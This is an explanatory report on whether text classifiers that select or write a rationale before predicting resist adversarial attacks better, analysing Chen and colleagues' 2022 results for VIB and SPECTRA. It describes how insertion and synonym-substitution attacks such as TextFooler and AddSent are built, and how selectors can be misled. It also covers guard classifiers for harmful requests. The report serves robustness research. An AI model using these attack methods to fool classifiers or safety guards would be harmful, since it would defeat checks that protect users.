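# Do text classifiers that explain before they predict resist adversarial attacks better?

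## What are rationale-first classifiers and adversarial text attacks?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, a review as favourable or unfavourable, or a request as harmful or harmless. Most classifiers output only a label. A rationale-first classifier first outputs a *rationale*, the text that serves as the grounds for the label. The rationale can be a few words picked out of the input or an explanation in the model's own words.

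An adversarial attack on a classifier edits the input in a way that should not change the predicted label but does. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a favourable review, or swapping a word for a near-synonym, can change the output to "unfavourable". Researchers built the early rationale-first classifiers to let people check the grounds for a decision in fields such as medicine. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to measure whether these classifiers also resist attacks better.

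### One beer review, three classifiers

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, illustrate their method with a beer review. The reviewer expected something else but found the beer delicious, admired its "very pleasant ruby red-amber color", noticed little carbonation, and liked the smell of caramel. The reviewer gave it five stars for look and four for smell. Suppose the task is to predict from the text alone whether the look rating is positive or negative.

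A *full-context model* is an ordinary classifier. It takes in the whole review, including the remarks about smell, and returns "positive" without indicating which words mattered.

An *extractive* model has two parts. A *selector* marks each word of the review as kept or dropped; here it should keep the phrase about the colour. A *predictor* then labels the review from that phrase alone. Lei and colleagues introduced this two-stage design for neural text models, and most later work on extractive rationales builds on it. Papers also call the selector the "generator", "rationalizer" or "extractor", and Guerreiro and Martins (2021) note in *SPECTRA* that the whole family is known as "select-predict" or "explain-predict" models.

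A *free-text* model writes out its reasons. Given the same review, a language model might produce "The reviewer admires the colour, and the low carbonation is a minor complaint" and then "positive". Intermediate reasoning like this, which a language model writes before its answer, is usually called *chain of thought*.

Extractive and free-text models predict the label from different text, which matters for attacks. An extractive model discards most of the review before predicting, while a free-text model normally keeps the entire review and adds its explanation to the end. Chen and colleagues tested only extractive models, so the evidence on the two designs comes from largely separate experiments.

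### Notation and training

Write x for the input, a sequence of words. The selector R outputs a *mask* z = R(x), which has one entry per word: 1 to keep it, 0 to drop it. (Some models select whole sentences, with one entry per sentence.) The predictor C outputs the label

ŷ = C(z ⊙ x),

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position, so that a dropped word becomes a blank. In the same notation a full-context model computes ŷ = C(x), and a free-text model writes an explanation e = E(x) and then computes ŷ = C(x, e).

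In the basic version of the design, nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data contain only reviews and their ratings, and the two stages learn together from the label. Lei and colleagues minimise a cost with three parts:

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here y is the correct rating, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants that the researcher sets. The squared term penalises wrong predictions (a model that chooses between categories uses cross-entropy instead). The λ₁ term counts the kept words. The λ₂ term counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", from the middle of the review, has six words and two switches, so its penalty is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. The penalty for six isolated words from different parts of the review would be 6λ₁ + 12λ₂.

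The length penalty is essential because without one the selector is free to keep everything, which makes the model a standard full-context classifier (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019, *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*). Later papers tend to control the amount of text more directly. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) penalises the gap between the share of words selected and a preset target. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) selects sentences, and pulls the selector's probabilities towards a prior whose sparsity the researcher can set. Chen and colleagues call this model VIB, for "variational information bottleneck".

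The yes/no mask makes the selector hard to train. Neural networks learn by adjusting each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the training loss, which requires that a small change in a weight produce a small change in the loss. With a yes/no mask, a small change in the selector's weights has no effect until some word flips from dropped to kept. Trying every mask is also impractical. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average about 145 words, and a review of that length has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible masks.

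Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling. Their selector outputs a probability for each word. During training, they sampled a few masks from these probabilities, computed the loss for each, and adjusted the selector to make the lower-loss masks more likely. This works, but estimates from so few samples are noisy and, according to Guerreiro and Martins, the resulting models vary considerably between training runs.

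A *continuous relaxation* keeps the random draw but allows values between keeping a word and dropping it. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) describes the version that VIB uses. For each word, the method adds random noise to the selector's score, divides the sum by a number called the temperature, and squashes the result into the range between 0 and 1. If the score plus noise is 1, a temperature of 1 gives a mask entry of 0.73, and a temperature of 0.1 gives one above 0.9999. At moderate temperatures, the mask reduces the weight of words instead of deleting them, and small changes in the selector lead to small changes in the training loss. As the temperature approaches zero, the entries approach 0 or 1. After training, VIB stops sampling and keeps the highest-scoring sentences or words up to a fixed quota.

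Bastings and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They draw each mask entry from a distribution between 0 and 1, stretch it slightly past both ends, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The mask then contains exact zeros and ones along with some intermediate values, and training can still adjust the selector smoothly.

Guerreiro and Martins select words without sampling. Their selector scores every word, and an optimisation routine then looks for the mask with the highest total score within a budget (20% of the words for film reviews, for instance), with a bonus for keeping neighbouring words together. The routine, LP-SparseMAP, comes from Niculae and Martins (2020), *LP-SparseMAP*. It allows mask entries between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty on their squares, which makes the solution respond to the scores in a way that training can use. Many entries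 are still exactly zero. The method is deterministic, so the same scores always give the same mask.

### Rationale before label, or label before rationale

Many explanation methods work in the opposite order, trying to identify which words were responsible for a label after the classifier has produced it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) surveys these *post-hoc* methods. Some compute how sensitive the output is to each word, some delete or alter words and measure how the output changes, and others fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour. None of these methods changes the label, so adding a post-hoc explanation doesn't make a classifier any easier or harder to fool.

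This report considers only models whose label comes after the rationale and can depend on it. A method's name does not always show whether it meets this condition. Brinner and Zarrieß, for example, call their model a "rationalized transformer predictor", but it outputs a label and a rationale in a single pass. They train the classifying part on the complete, unaltered input and use the rationale only to mark which words that part relied on. They regard this as an advantage because the rationale explains the classification instead of dictating it, and accuracy should not suffer. It is a drawback for robustness, because an inserted sentence reaches the classifying part whether or not the rationale includes it.

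Putting the rationale first does not guarantee a sensible rationale, though. Brinner and Zarrieß describe an extreme case in which the selector works out the label itself and encodes it in its selection, for example by always selecting a certain kind of word for positive reviews. The predictor then only has to decode the label. Yuan and colleagues found that selection also got worse when they replaced older recurrent networks with BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018. On reviews of beer aroma, the basic two-stage model's agreement with human-marked words fell from an F1 score of 41.8 to 32.0 (F1 combines the share of selected words that humans had marked with the share of human-marked words that the model selected). Chen and colleagues built their selectors on BERT, so this weakness is relevant to their robustness tests.

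### Kinds of attack

Attacks on text differ in the unit they change, in what they do to it, and in what the attacker knows.

An adversarial text attack usually inserts or replaces characters ("horrible" becomes "horrib1e"), words or sentences. An *insertion attack* adds text without changing the original wording. In their beer-review tests, Chen and colleagues insert a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" into a positive review of a beer. The correct label stays positive because the inserted sentence is about tea. A *word-substitution attack* replaces words with near-synonyms or misspellings.

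Most insertion attacks are modeled on Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They tested systems that answer questions about short passages, but the technique also applies to classifiers. In one example, the passage is about American football and the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer is John Elway. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, and a system that had answered correctly now answered "Jeff Dean". To write such sentences, they changed the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, made up an answer of the right type, and used rules to combine the two into a statement. They then paid crowdworkers to fix the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicted the correct answer.

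TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is the standard example of a word-substitution attack. It ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's confidence. It then replaces words with near-synonyms, starting with the most influential word, until the label flips. For each word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. One negative film review described characters as "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed a recurrent network's classification of the review.

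Jia and Liang observe that the two kinds of attack exploit opposite faults. Substitution works on an *oversensitive* model, whose output changes even though the meaning has not. Their insertions work on an *overstable* model, which fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

Attacks differ in how much access to the target model they need. Jia and Liang's simplest attack, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence and needs no access to the model. Their AddSent attack tries several sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging one, which takes a few queries. AddAny searches for a string of ten words, grammatical or not, and needs many queries and the model's output probabilities. TextFooler also uses queries and confidence scores. An attacker with full access to the model's internals can compute directly which changes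 would do the most damage. Chen and colleagues excluded such attacks, reasoning that they "would probably break all models".

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs the input with knowledge of the defence. Against a two-stage classifier, the attacker would look for a sentence that the selector is likely to keep. An attacker who can only send queries can still be adaptive, because they may know that the classifier has a selector. The inserted sentences in the study by Chen and colleagues are not adaptive, because every model faces the same ones.

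All of these attacks depend on the correct label staying the same, which is disputed for word substitution. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge the individual substitutions from four attacks and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. These findings can both be true, since a poor synonym may distort a sentence without changing whether the review is positive or negative. But some of the "errors" in substitution experiments are probably reasonable labels for distorted text. The assumption that the label stays the same is better supported for insertion, where people scored only 3.4 points lower on Jia and Liang's AddOneSent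 passages than on the originals.

### Measuring robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model labels correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share it labels correctly after the attack changes them. The *drop* is the difference between the two in percentage points. The *attack success rate* is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. For example, when Jin and colleagues cut one model's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%, the drop was 80.8 points and the success rate was 80.8/84.3, or 95.8%.

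These measures can rank two models differently. Take 100 reviews and an attack that never turns a wrong answer into a right one:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy under attack | 70% | 65% |
| Drop | 20 points | 10 points |
| Attack success rate | 22% | 13% |

Model B's accuracy drops half as much as model A's, and its attack success rate is much lower, yet model A gets five more reviews right under attack. Some of B's apparent robustness comes from getting fewer reviews right before the attack. In the extreme case, a program that always answers "positive" has an accuracy drop of zero, because no edit can change its output.

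A drop in accuracy under attack means little without the accuracies before and after the attack, especially for rationale-first models, because discarding most of the input often lowers accuracy on clean text. In the question-answering test by Chen and colleagues, VIB lost 20.6 points under attack and the full-context model lost 28.1, but VIB started so much lower that it still finished behind, at 56.5 against 59.1.

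The figures also depend on how hard the attacker tried. The same question-answering system scored 46.9 under AddOneSent and 34.2 under AddSent, although both attacks drew sentences from the same pool. For attacks that use queries, the figures also depend on which model the attacker queried. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the altered film reviews that Jin and colleagues had built to fool a convolutional network, but its accuracy was 13.6% when they ran TextFooler against BERT itself on that dataset. If an experimenter builds substitutions against a full-context model and reuses them on a rationale-first one, the second model will look robust even if it isn't.

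## Why might a rationale make a classifier harder to fool?

A rationale could protect a classifier in four ways. It could keep the attacker's text away from the predictor (filtering), limit how much text of any kind gets through (limited capacity), help the model learn to rely on content instead of shortcuts (better features), or give the model more steps to work out the answer (more computation). The first two apply to extractive models, and the last two apply mainly to free-text models.

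### Filtering

Chen and colleagues expected extractive models to resist insertion attacks because the selector can mask out the inserted sentence, which "shields" the predictor from it. The argument takes two lines. Let A(x) be the text after the attack, and let s(x) be the words that the selector keeps from x, in order. Suppose that the predictor's label depends only on those words, so that ŷ = C(s(x)). Then:

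- if s(A(x)) = s(x), then C(s(A(x))) = C(s(x));
- so if the label changes, s(A(x)) ≠ s(x).

Inserted text can fool the classifier only by changing what the selector keeps. The selector must either pick some of the inserted words or drop some of the original evidence. If someone adds "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review, the label won't change as long as the selector still returns only the phrase about the beer's colour.

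The supposition is not quite true, because the predictor's output may also depend on where the words are. Dropped words become blanks, so a sentence added at the start of a review moves every kept word along by a few places, while one added at the end moves none. BERT represents a word as the sum of one vector for the word and another for its position, so moving a word slightly changes its representation. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of renumbering positions, so that a sentence started at position 101, say, instead of position 1. Models fine-tuned with one starting position did worse with another. But the smallest shift in that test was 100 positions, and "The tea looks horrible" moves a review by about five, so the effect of a real insertion is probably much smaller.

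If the selector keeps a fixed percentage of the words, added text can also change the selection slightly, even when every original word keeps its score. For example, a selector that keeps 20% of a 145-word review keeps 29 words. Adding a five-word sentence raises the quota to 30, so the selector must keep one more word.

More seriously, the selector reads the whole attacked text. Its score for each word depends on the surrounding words, and it is a neural network that an attacker can study and mislead like any other. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used full access to the models to search for text that would mislead the selector. In one example, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" into a beer review left the label correct but made the selector choose obviously wrong words. Filtering therefore moves the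 weak point from the predictor to the selector. This helps only if models can recognise relevant text more reliably than they can classify it, which seems plausible when the attacker adds an off-topic sentence but less so when the added sentence is written to resemble the evidence.

Filtering is also poorly suited to defending against word substitution. If an attacker replaces a word inside the evidence, the selector cannot restore the original, so it must either pass on the altered word or lose that piece of evidence. Substitutions elsewhere do nothing unless they change the selection, which narrows the attacker's options a little. However, TextFooler would target the rationale anyway, because it ranks words by the effect of deleting them, and deleting a word that the selector already drops will usually change nothing.

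Free-text models normally get no protection from filtering at all, since the label step still reads the full input.

### Limited capacity

A short selection might help even when the selector makes mistakes, because it limits how much misleading text can reach the predictor. But it also limits the genuine evidence the predictor sees. The five-word insertion from the earlier example makes up 3% of a 150-word attacked review. If the selector keeps all five words in a 30-word rationale, they make up 17% of the predictor's input and displace words that might have outweighed them. An insertion that gets past the selector may therefore do more damage than it would to a full-context model.

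The idea has a formal version, the *information bottleneck*. If X is the input, Y the label and T whatever the classifier retains from X, training minimises

−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the penalty for retaining information about the input. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, added a compressing layer between BERT and its final classifying layer to remove features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily manipulate. On film reviews, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 0.8% to 52.2%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 91.5%, although they attacked only 200 reviews.

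This is good evidence for compression, but their layer compresses the network's internal features and does not select text. The VIB model from the previous section applies the same principle much more crudely, with a mask that either keeps a whole word or removes it. If the selector keeps a misleading near-synonym, the predictor receives it in full.

Counting words can also understate how much a selection conveys, because the selector can encode the label in its choice of words, as in the extreme case that Brinner and Zarrieß describe. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved this for selectors and predictors that learn together. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, then a model penalized for each selected feature does best by selecting at most one and using the choice of feature to signal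 the label. In their example with images of handwritten digits, a model that selected a single pixel per image reached 96% accuracy, even though no single pixel identifies a digit. Similarly, selecting one word from a 145-word review can send any of 145 messages, which is more than the two needed for a positive/negative label.

A model like this gets no protection from its tiny rationale, because the real decision is made by the selector, which reads the whole text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes a case in which the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive". This pattern wasn't in the training data, but the selector created it by choosing full stops from positive texts.

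### Better features

Classifiers often learn shortcuts called *spurious correlations*, in which a feature goes with a label in the training data but does not determine it. For example, SNLI is a widely used dataset for training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) shows that the words "sleeping" and "nobody" appear disproportionately often in its contradictions. A model can do well by reacting to those words without comparing the sentences. An attacker can exploit this by adding one of the words wherever it leaves the correct label unchanged.

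Training on explanations might make a classifier harder to fool. To reproduce an explanation such as "a man playing the guitar is awake, so he cannot be sleeping", a model has to represent what the man is doing, and it could then use that representation to predict the label. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) argue for this effect in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*.

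The mechanism works only if the label and the explanation depend on the same features, and training doesn't guarantee that. A model can predict the label from the word "sleeping" and separately learn to write fluent explanations. Ross and colleagues found that training on human-written explanations sometimes reduced reliance on spurious correlations when training examples were scarce, but tended to increase it when they were plentiful. Their models had at most 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

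A model can also learn better features without writing the rationale first. The models that Ross and colleagues trained wrote the explanation after the label, so any benefit had to come from training. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) even gives a reason to expect rationale-first training to be worse. The training explanations come from a generator that already knows the correct label, so the model learns to predict the label from explanations written with that knowledge. At test time, it has to write its own explanation without knowing the label. In disease prediction, putting the explanation first reduced performance, and moving the same text after the label restored it. An attack could make the problem worse, because an explanation that repeats the inserted sentence would carry the error directly into the label.

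### More computation

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers. A classifier that outputs only a label sends the text through them once, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing T intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) raises this limit to about T steps, because each token becomes input for the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) also shows that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, and that the gain depends on how many it writes.

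A classifier could use the extra steps to restate the task, list the evidence and check whether each piece is relevant. "The tea looks horrible" should fail that check if the question is about a beer. There is some support for this from models that reason at length: Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more reasoning often made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks. The benefit may depend on circumstances, such as how closely the components of the attacked input resemble the training data (*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes this) or whether attackers can see the reasoning, which Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found to reverse the effect in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*

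This mechanism matters only if the task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows. Recognising that a sentence is about tea probably doesn't need that many. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) makes a similar point about labelling requests as harmful or harmless, but expects reasoning to help more when the policy has several interacting rules.

The content of the reasoning may also be irrelevant. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that, with suitable training, transformers did better on certain problems when they could output meaningless dots before answering. However, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) presents evidence that the written tokens store intermediate results, though only for two synthetic tasks and one small model.

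### A rationale adds no information about the label

Whatever a model writes, it writes on the basis of the input it received, including the attack. Let X be that input, Y the correct label and R the rationale. The model never sees Y, so once X is fixed, the probability of writing a particular rationale is the same whatever the correct label is: p(r | x, y) = p(r | x). Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x, r) = p(r | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(r | x) = p(y | x).

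A perfect reader of the input would learn nothing more about the label from the rationale (I(Y; R | X) = 0). Na applies this argument to guard classifiers. It is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) summarises as the principle that processing data can make a computation tractable but cannot create information.

Real classifiers, however, don't extract all the information in their input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. The message contains the opponent's plans in the information-theoretic sense, but it is useless until someone decrypts it. A chain of thought could help in the same way, by making the answer easier to compute. Na accepts this point. The argument also assumes a trained model working alone, but human explanations can add information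 during training, and a model that looks something up while reasoning gets information that was not in the input.

Reasoning cannot recover evidence that an attack has destroyed. If a substitution removes the only word that settled the label, the classifier can only guess the label from context. An insertion leaves all of the original evidence in place, so the classifier has more to reason from.

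### A rationale may justify a label already settled

A model's initial verdict is the label it would give from the input alone. If reasoning changes that verdict on at most a share ε of inputs, it can correct errors on at most that share. For example, if ε is 5% and an attack lowers the initial verdict's accuracy by 30 points, reasoning can recover at most 5 of them. Na argues that reasoning rarely changes a guard classifier's verdict, because training rewards reasoning that supports the verdict, and reports measurements consistent with this. But a value of ε measured on ordinary inputs may not hold under attack. An attack makes more initial verdicts wrong, and if reasoning overturns any verdicts, it probably overturns wrong ones more often.

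Other evidence on when models settle on an answer is mixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read the final answer from a model's internal activations before the reasoning began, and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), however, for at least the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe did no better than a text-only probe, and it became accurate only at the end. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that reading an answer early with a probe does not prove that the model has committed to it.

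### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Errors under attack concentrate where the selection changed; insertion does less damage than substitution inside the evidence | Labels often flip although the selector kept the same words |
| Limited capacity | The drop shrinks as the budget shrinks, even where the selector keeps some attack text | Shorter selections have equal or larger drops |
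| Better features | The gain remains when the model gives the label first, and is largest for attacks that use shortcuts in the training data | The gain disappears when the model stops writing explanations |
| More computation | The gain grows with the length of the reasoning, mostly on tasks that need several steps | The model gives the same labels under attack with and without reasoning |

Chen and colleagues provide a measure for testing filtering, the *attack capture rate*, which is the share of the inserted text that the selector keeps. If filtering helps, performance should drop less where the capture rate is lower. This correlation would not be conclusive, since the inputs on which the selector fails may be harder to classify anyway. A cleaner test is to run the predictor on the attacked text with the selection from the clean text. Any errors that the attack still causes must then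 come from shifted positions.

A rationale might make a classifier more robust through better features learned from the explanations or through extra computation at test time, and these effects are difficult to separate. A *same-base comparison* takes two models with the same architecture and data and trains only one of them to reason before labelling. If the reasoning model is more robust, either effect could be the cause. Making it answer immediately would help to tell them apart, because the gain should remain if it came from better features and disappear if it came from extra computation.

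## Do classifiers that select their evidence resist inserted sentences?

Models that select their evidence often lose less accuracy than full-context models when someone inserts a misleading sentence, but they can also lose much more. The main evidence is a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, which compared two selecting models with a full-context model on five datasets. The selecting models' accuracy fell less on four of the datasets, but roughly twice as much on the fifth, a set of hotel reviews. All of the models used BERT, which much larger language models have since overtaken.

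### The tasks and the inserted text

Three of the datasets pair a passage with a claim or a question. In FEVER, the model decides whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. In SQuAD, it finds the answer in the passage, so SQuAD is not strictly a classification task and is scored by F1 for overlap with the correct answer instead of accuracy. The other two datasets are Beer, which has the same kind of reviews as the earlier examples, and Hotel, which has TripAdvisor reviews labeled for cleanliness. The selectors keep or drop whole sentences in the three passage tasks and single words in the reviews.

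Chen and colleagues trained the models only on unmodified text. They then added random words, a sentence from Wikipedia, or a sentence crafted to mislead the models to each test input.

For the passage tasks, they wrote the inserted sentence by changing the names and other details in the claim or question, much as Jia and Liang did. For example, they changed the FEVER claim "The Silver Surfer appears only in Icelandic comic books" to "The Carey Hayes appears only in scottish comic books", which looks like evidence about the claim but has no bearing on the Silver Surfer. For the reviews, they filled in short templates with an irrelevant object and an adjective to make sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" and "My car is very filthy". They tested each sentence at the start and at the end of the text, and averaged the two scores.

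Inserting random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only about one or two points, including the full-context model's, so a selector had almost nothing to protect against. The rest of the results concern the crafted sentences, which are still fairly mild attacks because none of them uses the model's gradients.

### How VIB and SPECTRA choose what to keep

VIB uses one BERT as the selector and a second BERT as the predictor. The selector reads the entire text and gives each sentence a probability of being kept. To get this probability, it joins BERT's vectors for the first and last tokens of the sentence and passes the result through a single linear layer. (For reviews, it does the same with the vector for each word.) Training minimises, on average over sampled masks,

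−log p(y | z ⊙ x) + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π).

The first term penalises wrong labels. In the second, pⱼ is the probability of keeping sentence j, π is the target share of text to keep, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π is 0.4, a sentence with a probability of 0.4 adds nothing to the loss, one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.55β, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.46β. Training therefore moves a sentence's probability away from π in either direction only where this improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty.

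VIB also uses the target share π as its quota at test time. Chen and colleagues based π on the average length of the evidence that people marked in each dataset: 10% for Beer, 15% for Hotel, 20% for MultiRC, 40% for FEVER and 70% for SQuAD.

Because its quota is fixed, VIB always keeps some sentences, however poor the candidates are. If one sentence is inserted into a ten-sentence FEVER passage, VIB keeps about four of the eleven. It therefore keeps the inserted sentence if that sentence outranks seven of the original ones, even if it looks like poor evidence. In SQuAD, where the quota is 70%, even a selector that chose at random would keep the inserted sentence most of the time.

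SPECTRA, the model from Guerreiro and Martins, finds its mask by optimisation instead. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, sⱼ is the score of word or sentence j, and the only constraint is a budget B on the total amount kept:

maximise Σⱼ sⱼzⱼ − ½ Σⱼ zⱼ², with every zⱼ between 0 and 1 and Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ B.

The solution is zⱼ = sⱼ − τ, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The threshold τ is the same for every word and rises until the sum of the mask entries fits the budget. For example, if three words have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.4 and the budget is 1, the threshold is 1.25 and the mask entries are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

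If an attacker adds a word with a score of 2.5 and the budget stays at 1, the threshold rises to 1.75. The new word gets 0.75, the word that had 0.75 falls to 0.25, and the word that had 0.25 falls to 0. Dividing the scores by a small temperature pushes the entries closer to 0 or 1, but the new word still displaces the old ones. VIB's quota also lets the new word displace old ones.

### Results for the crafted sentences

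Each cell below gives the score on unmodified text, the score under attack, and the drop in brackets. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores.

| Dataset | Full-context | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) |
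| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) |

The clearest success is on Beer, where adding one irrelevant sentence lowered the full-context model's score from 93.8% to 59.5%, below the 68.9% from always giving the most common label. SPECTRA's score fell only from 95.4% to 89.7%.

On Hotel, the full-context model fell from 99.5% to 79.3%, while SPECTRA fell from 94.5% to 51.3%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. (The text of the paper puts SPECTRA's loss at 46%, but its table gives 43.2 points. The first figure may be a relative one, since 43.2 is 46% of 94.5.)

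Chen and colleagues conclude that the selecting models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks. Their scores did generally fall less under attack there, but the selecting models usually started from a lower score than the full-context model. The next table shows how many points each selecting model was ahead of (+) or behind (−) the full-context model before and after the attack.

| Dataset | VIB, clean | VIB, attacked | SPECTRA, clean | SPECTRA, attacked |
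|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | −2.9 | +4.7 | −6.7 | −1.4 |
| MultiRC | −5.3 | +0.6 | −6.9 | +0.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | −10.1 | −2.6 | −21.7 | −13.6 |
| Beer | 0.0 | +28.5 | +1.6 | +30.2 |
| Hotel | −5.5 | −20.0 | −5.0 | −28.0 |

By this measure, VIB is ahead on three datasets and SPECTRA on two, but their leads on MultiRC are too small to be strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues list 4,841 test questions for MultiRC, so the standard error on an accuracy of 63% is about 0.7 points, which is larger than either lead. That leaves VIB clearly ahead on FEVER and Beer, and SPECTRA on Beer. The Hotel losses are too large to be sampling error, even though the scores appear to come from only about 200 reviews.

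A smaller drop makes up for a lower starting score only if attacks are common enough. On FEVER, VIB loses 2.9 points on clean inputs and gains 4.7 on attacked ones, so it comes out ahead only if more than about 38% of inputs are attacks. On MultiRC, the break-even point is about 90%. On Beer, VIB loses nothing on clean inputs, so it comes out ahead if there are any attacks. These calculations assume that all attacks resemble the ones in the experiment.

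A classifier can discard text without losing accuracy on clean inputs if it keeps the right evidence. Paranjape and colleagues trained a version of their classifier that saw only the evidence people had marked, both in training and at test time. It scored 76.6 on MultiRC, compared with 66.8 for a model that read the entire passage and 62.1 for VIB. On FEVER, the scores were 91.8, 89.5 and 84.7, in the same order. VIB's lower accuracy on these tasks therefore probably comes from choosing the wrong sentences.

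The comparison between selecting and full-context models is also slightly uneven. VIB and SPECTRA each contain two BERTs, one for selecting and one for predicting, while the full-context model has one. The additional network could account for some of the difference in robustness, perhaps a few points on FEVER, but it is unlikely to explain both a 28-point lead on Beer and a 20-point deficit on Hotel.

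### What the selectors kept under attack

Chen and colleagues examined what the selecting models chose by measuring the attack capture rate and *gold-rationale F1*, the F1 score for agreement between the selected text and the evidence that people had marked. A good selector has a low capture rate and a high F1.

An attack could do harm by displacing the genuine evidence from the rationale or by adding a decoy alongside it. Gold-rationale F1 helps to distinguish the two. On FEVER, VIB's gold-rationale F1 fell from 36.9 to 30.3, so the inserted sentences displaced some evidence, yet accuracy dropped only 5.2 points. On SQuAD, gold-rationale F1 fell only from 86.2 to 84.9, but VIB's task score dropped 20.6 points. VIB still selected the sentence containing the answer in nearly every case. It presumably selected the decoy too, so its predictor would have received both sentences, much as a full-context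 model does.

This fits a breakdown of the FEVER results, in which accuracy was highest when the rationale included the marked evidence and left out the attack.

On Hotel, VIB's accuracy fell by 34.8 points, even though its selector seems to have resisted the attack quite well by two measures. Its gold-rationale F1 only fell from 23.5 to 22.6, and its attack capture rate was 18.4%, about half its rate on MultiRC (35.8%).

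This happens because the capture rate for reviews counts words, and some words in an inserted sentence are more harmful than others. A selector that keeps only "filthy" from the five-word sentence "My car is very filthy" has a capture rate of just 20%, but it has kept the harmful word and removed the words that show the sentence is about a car.

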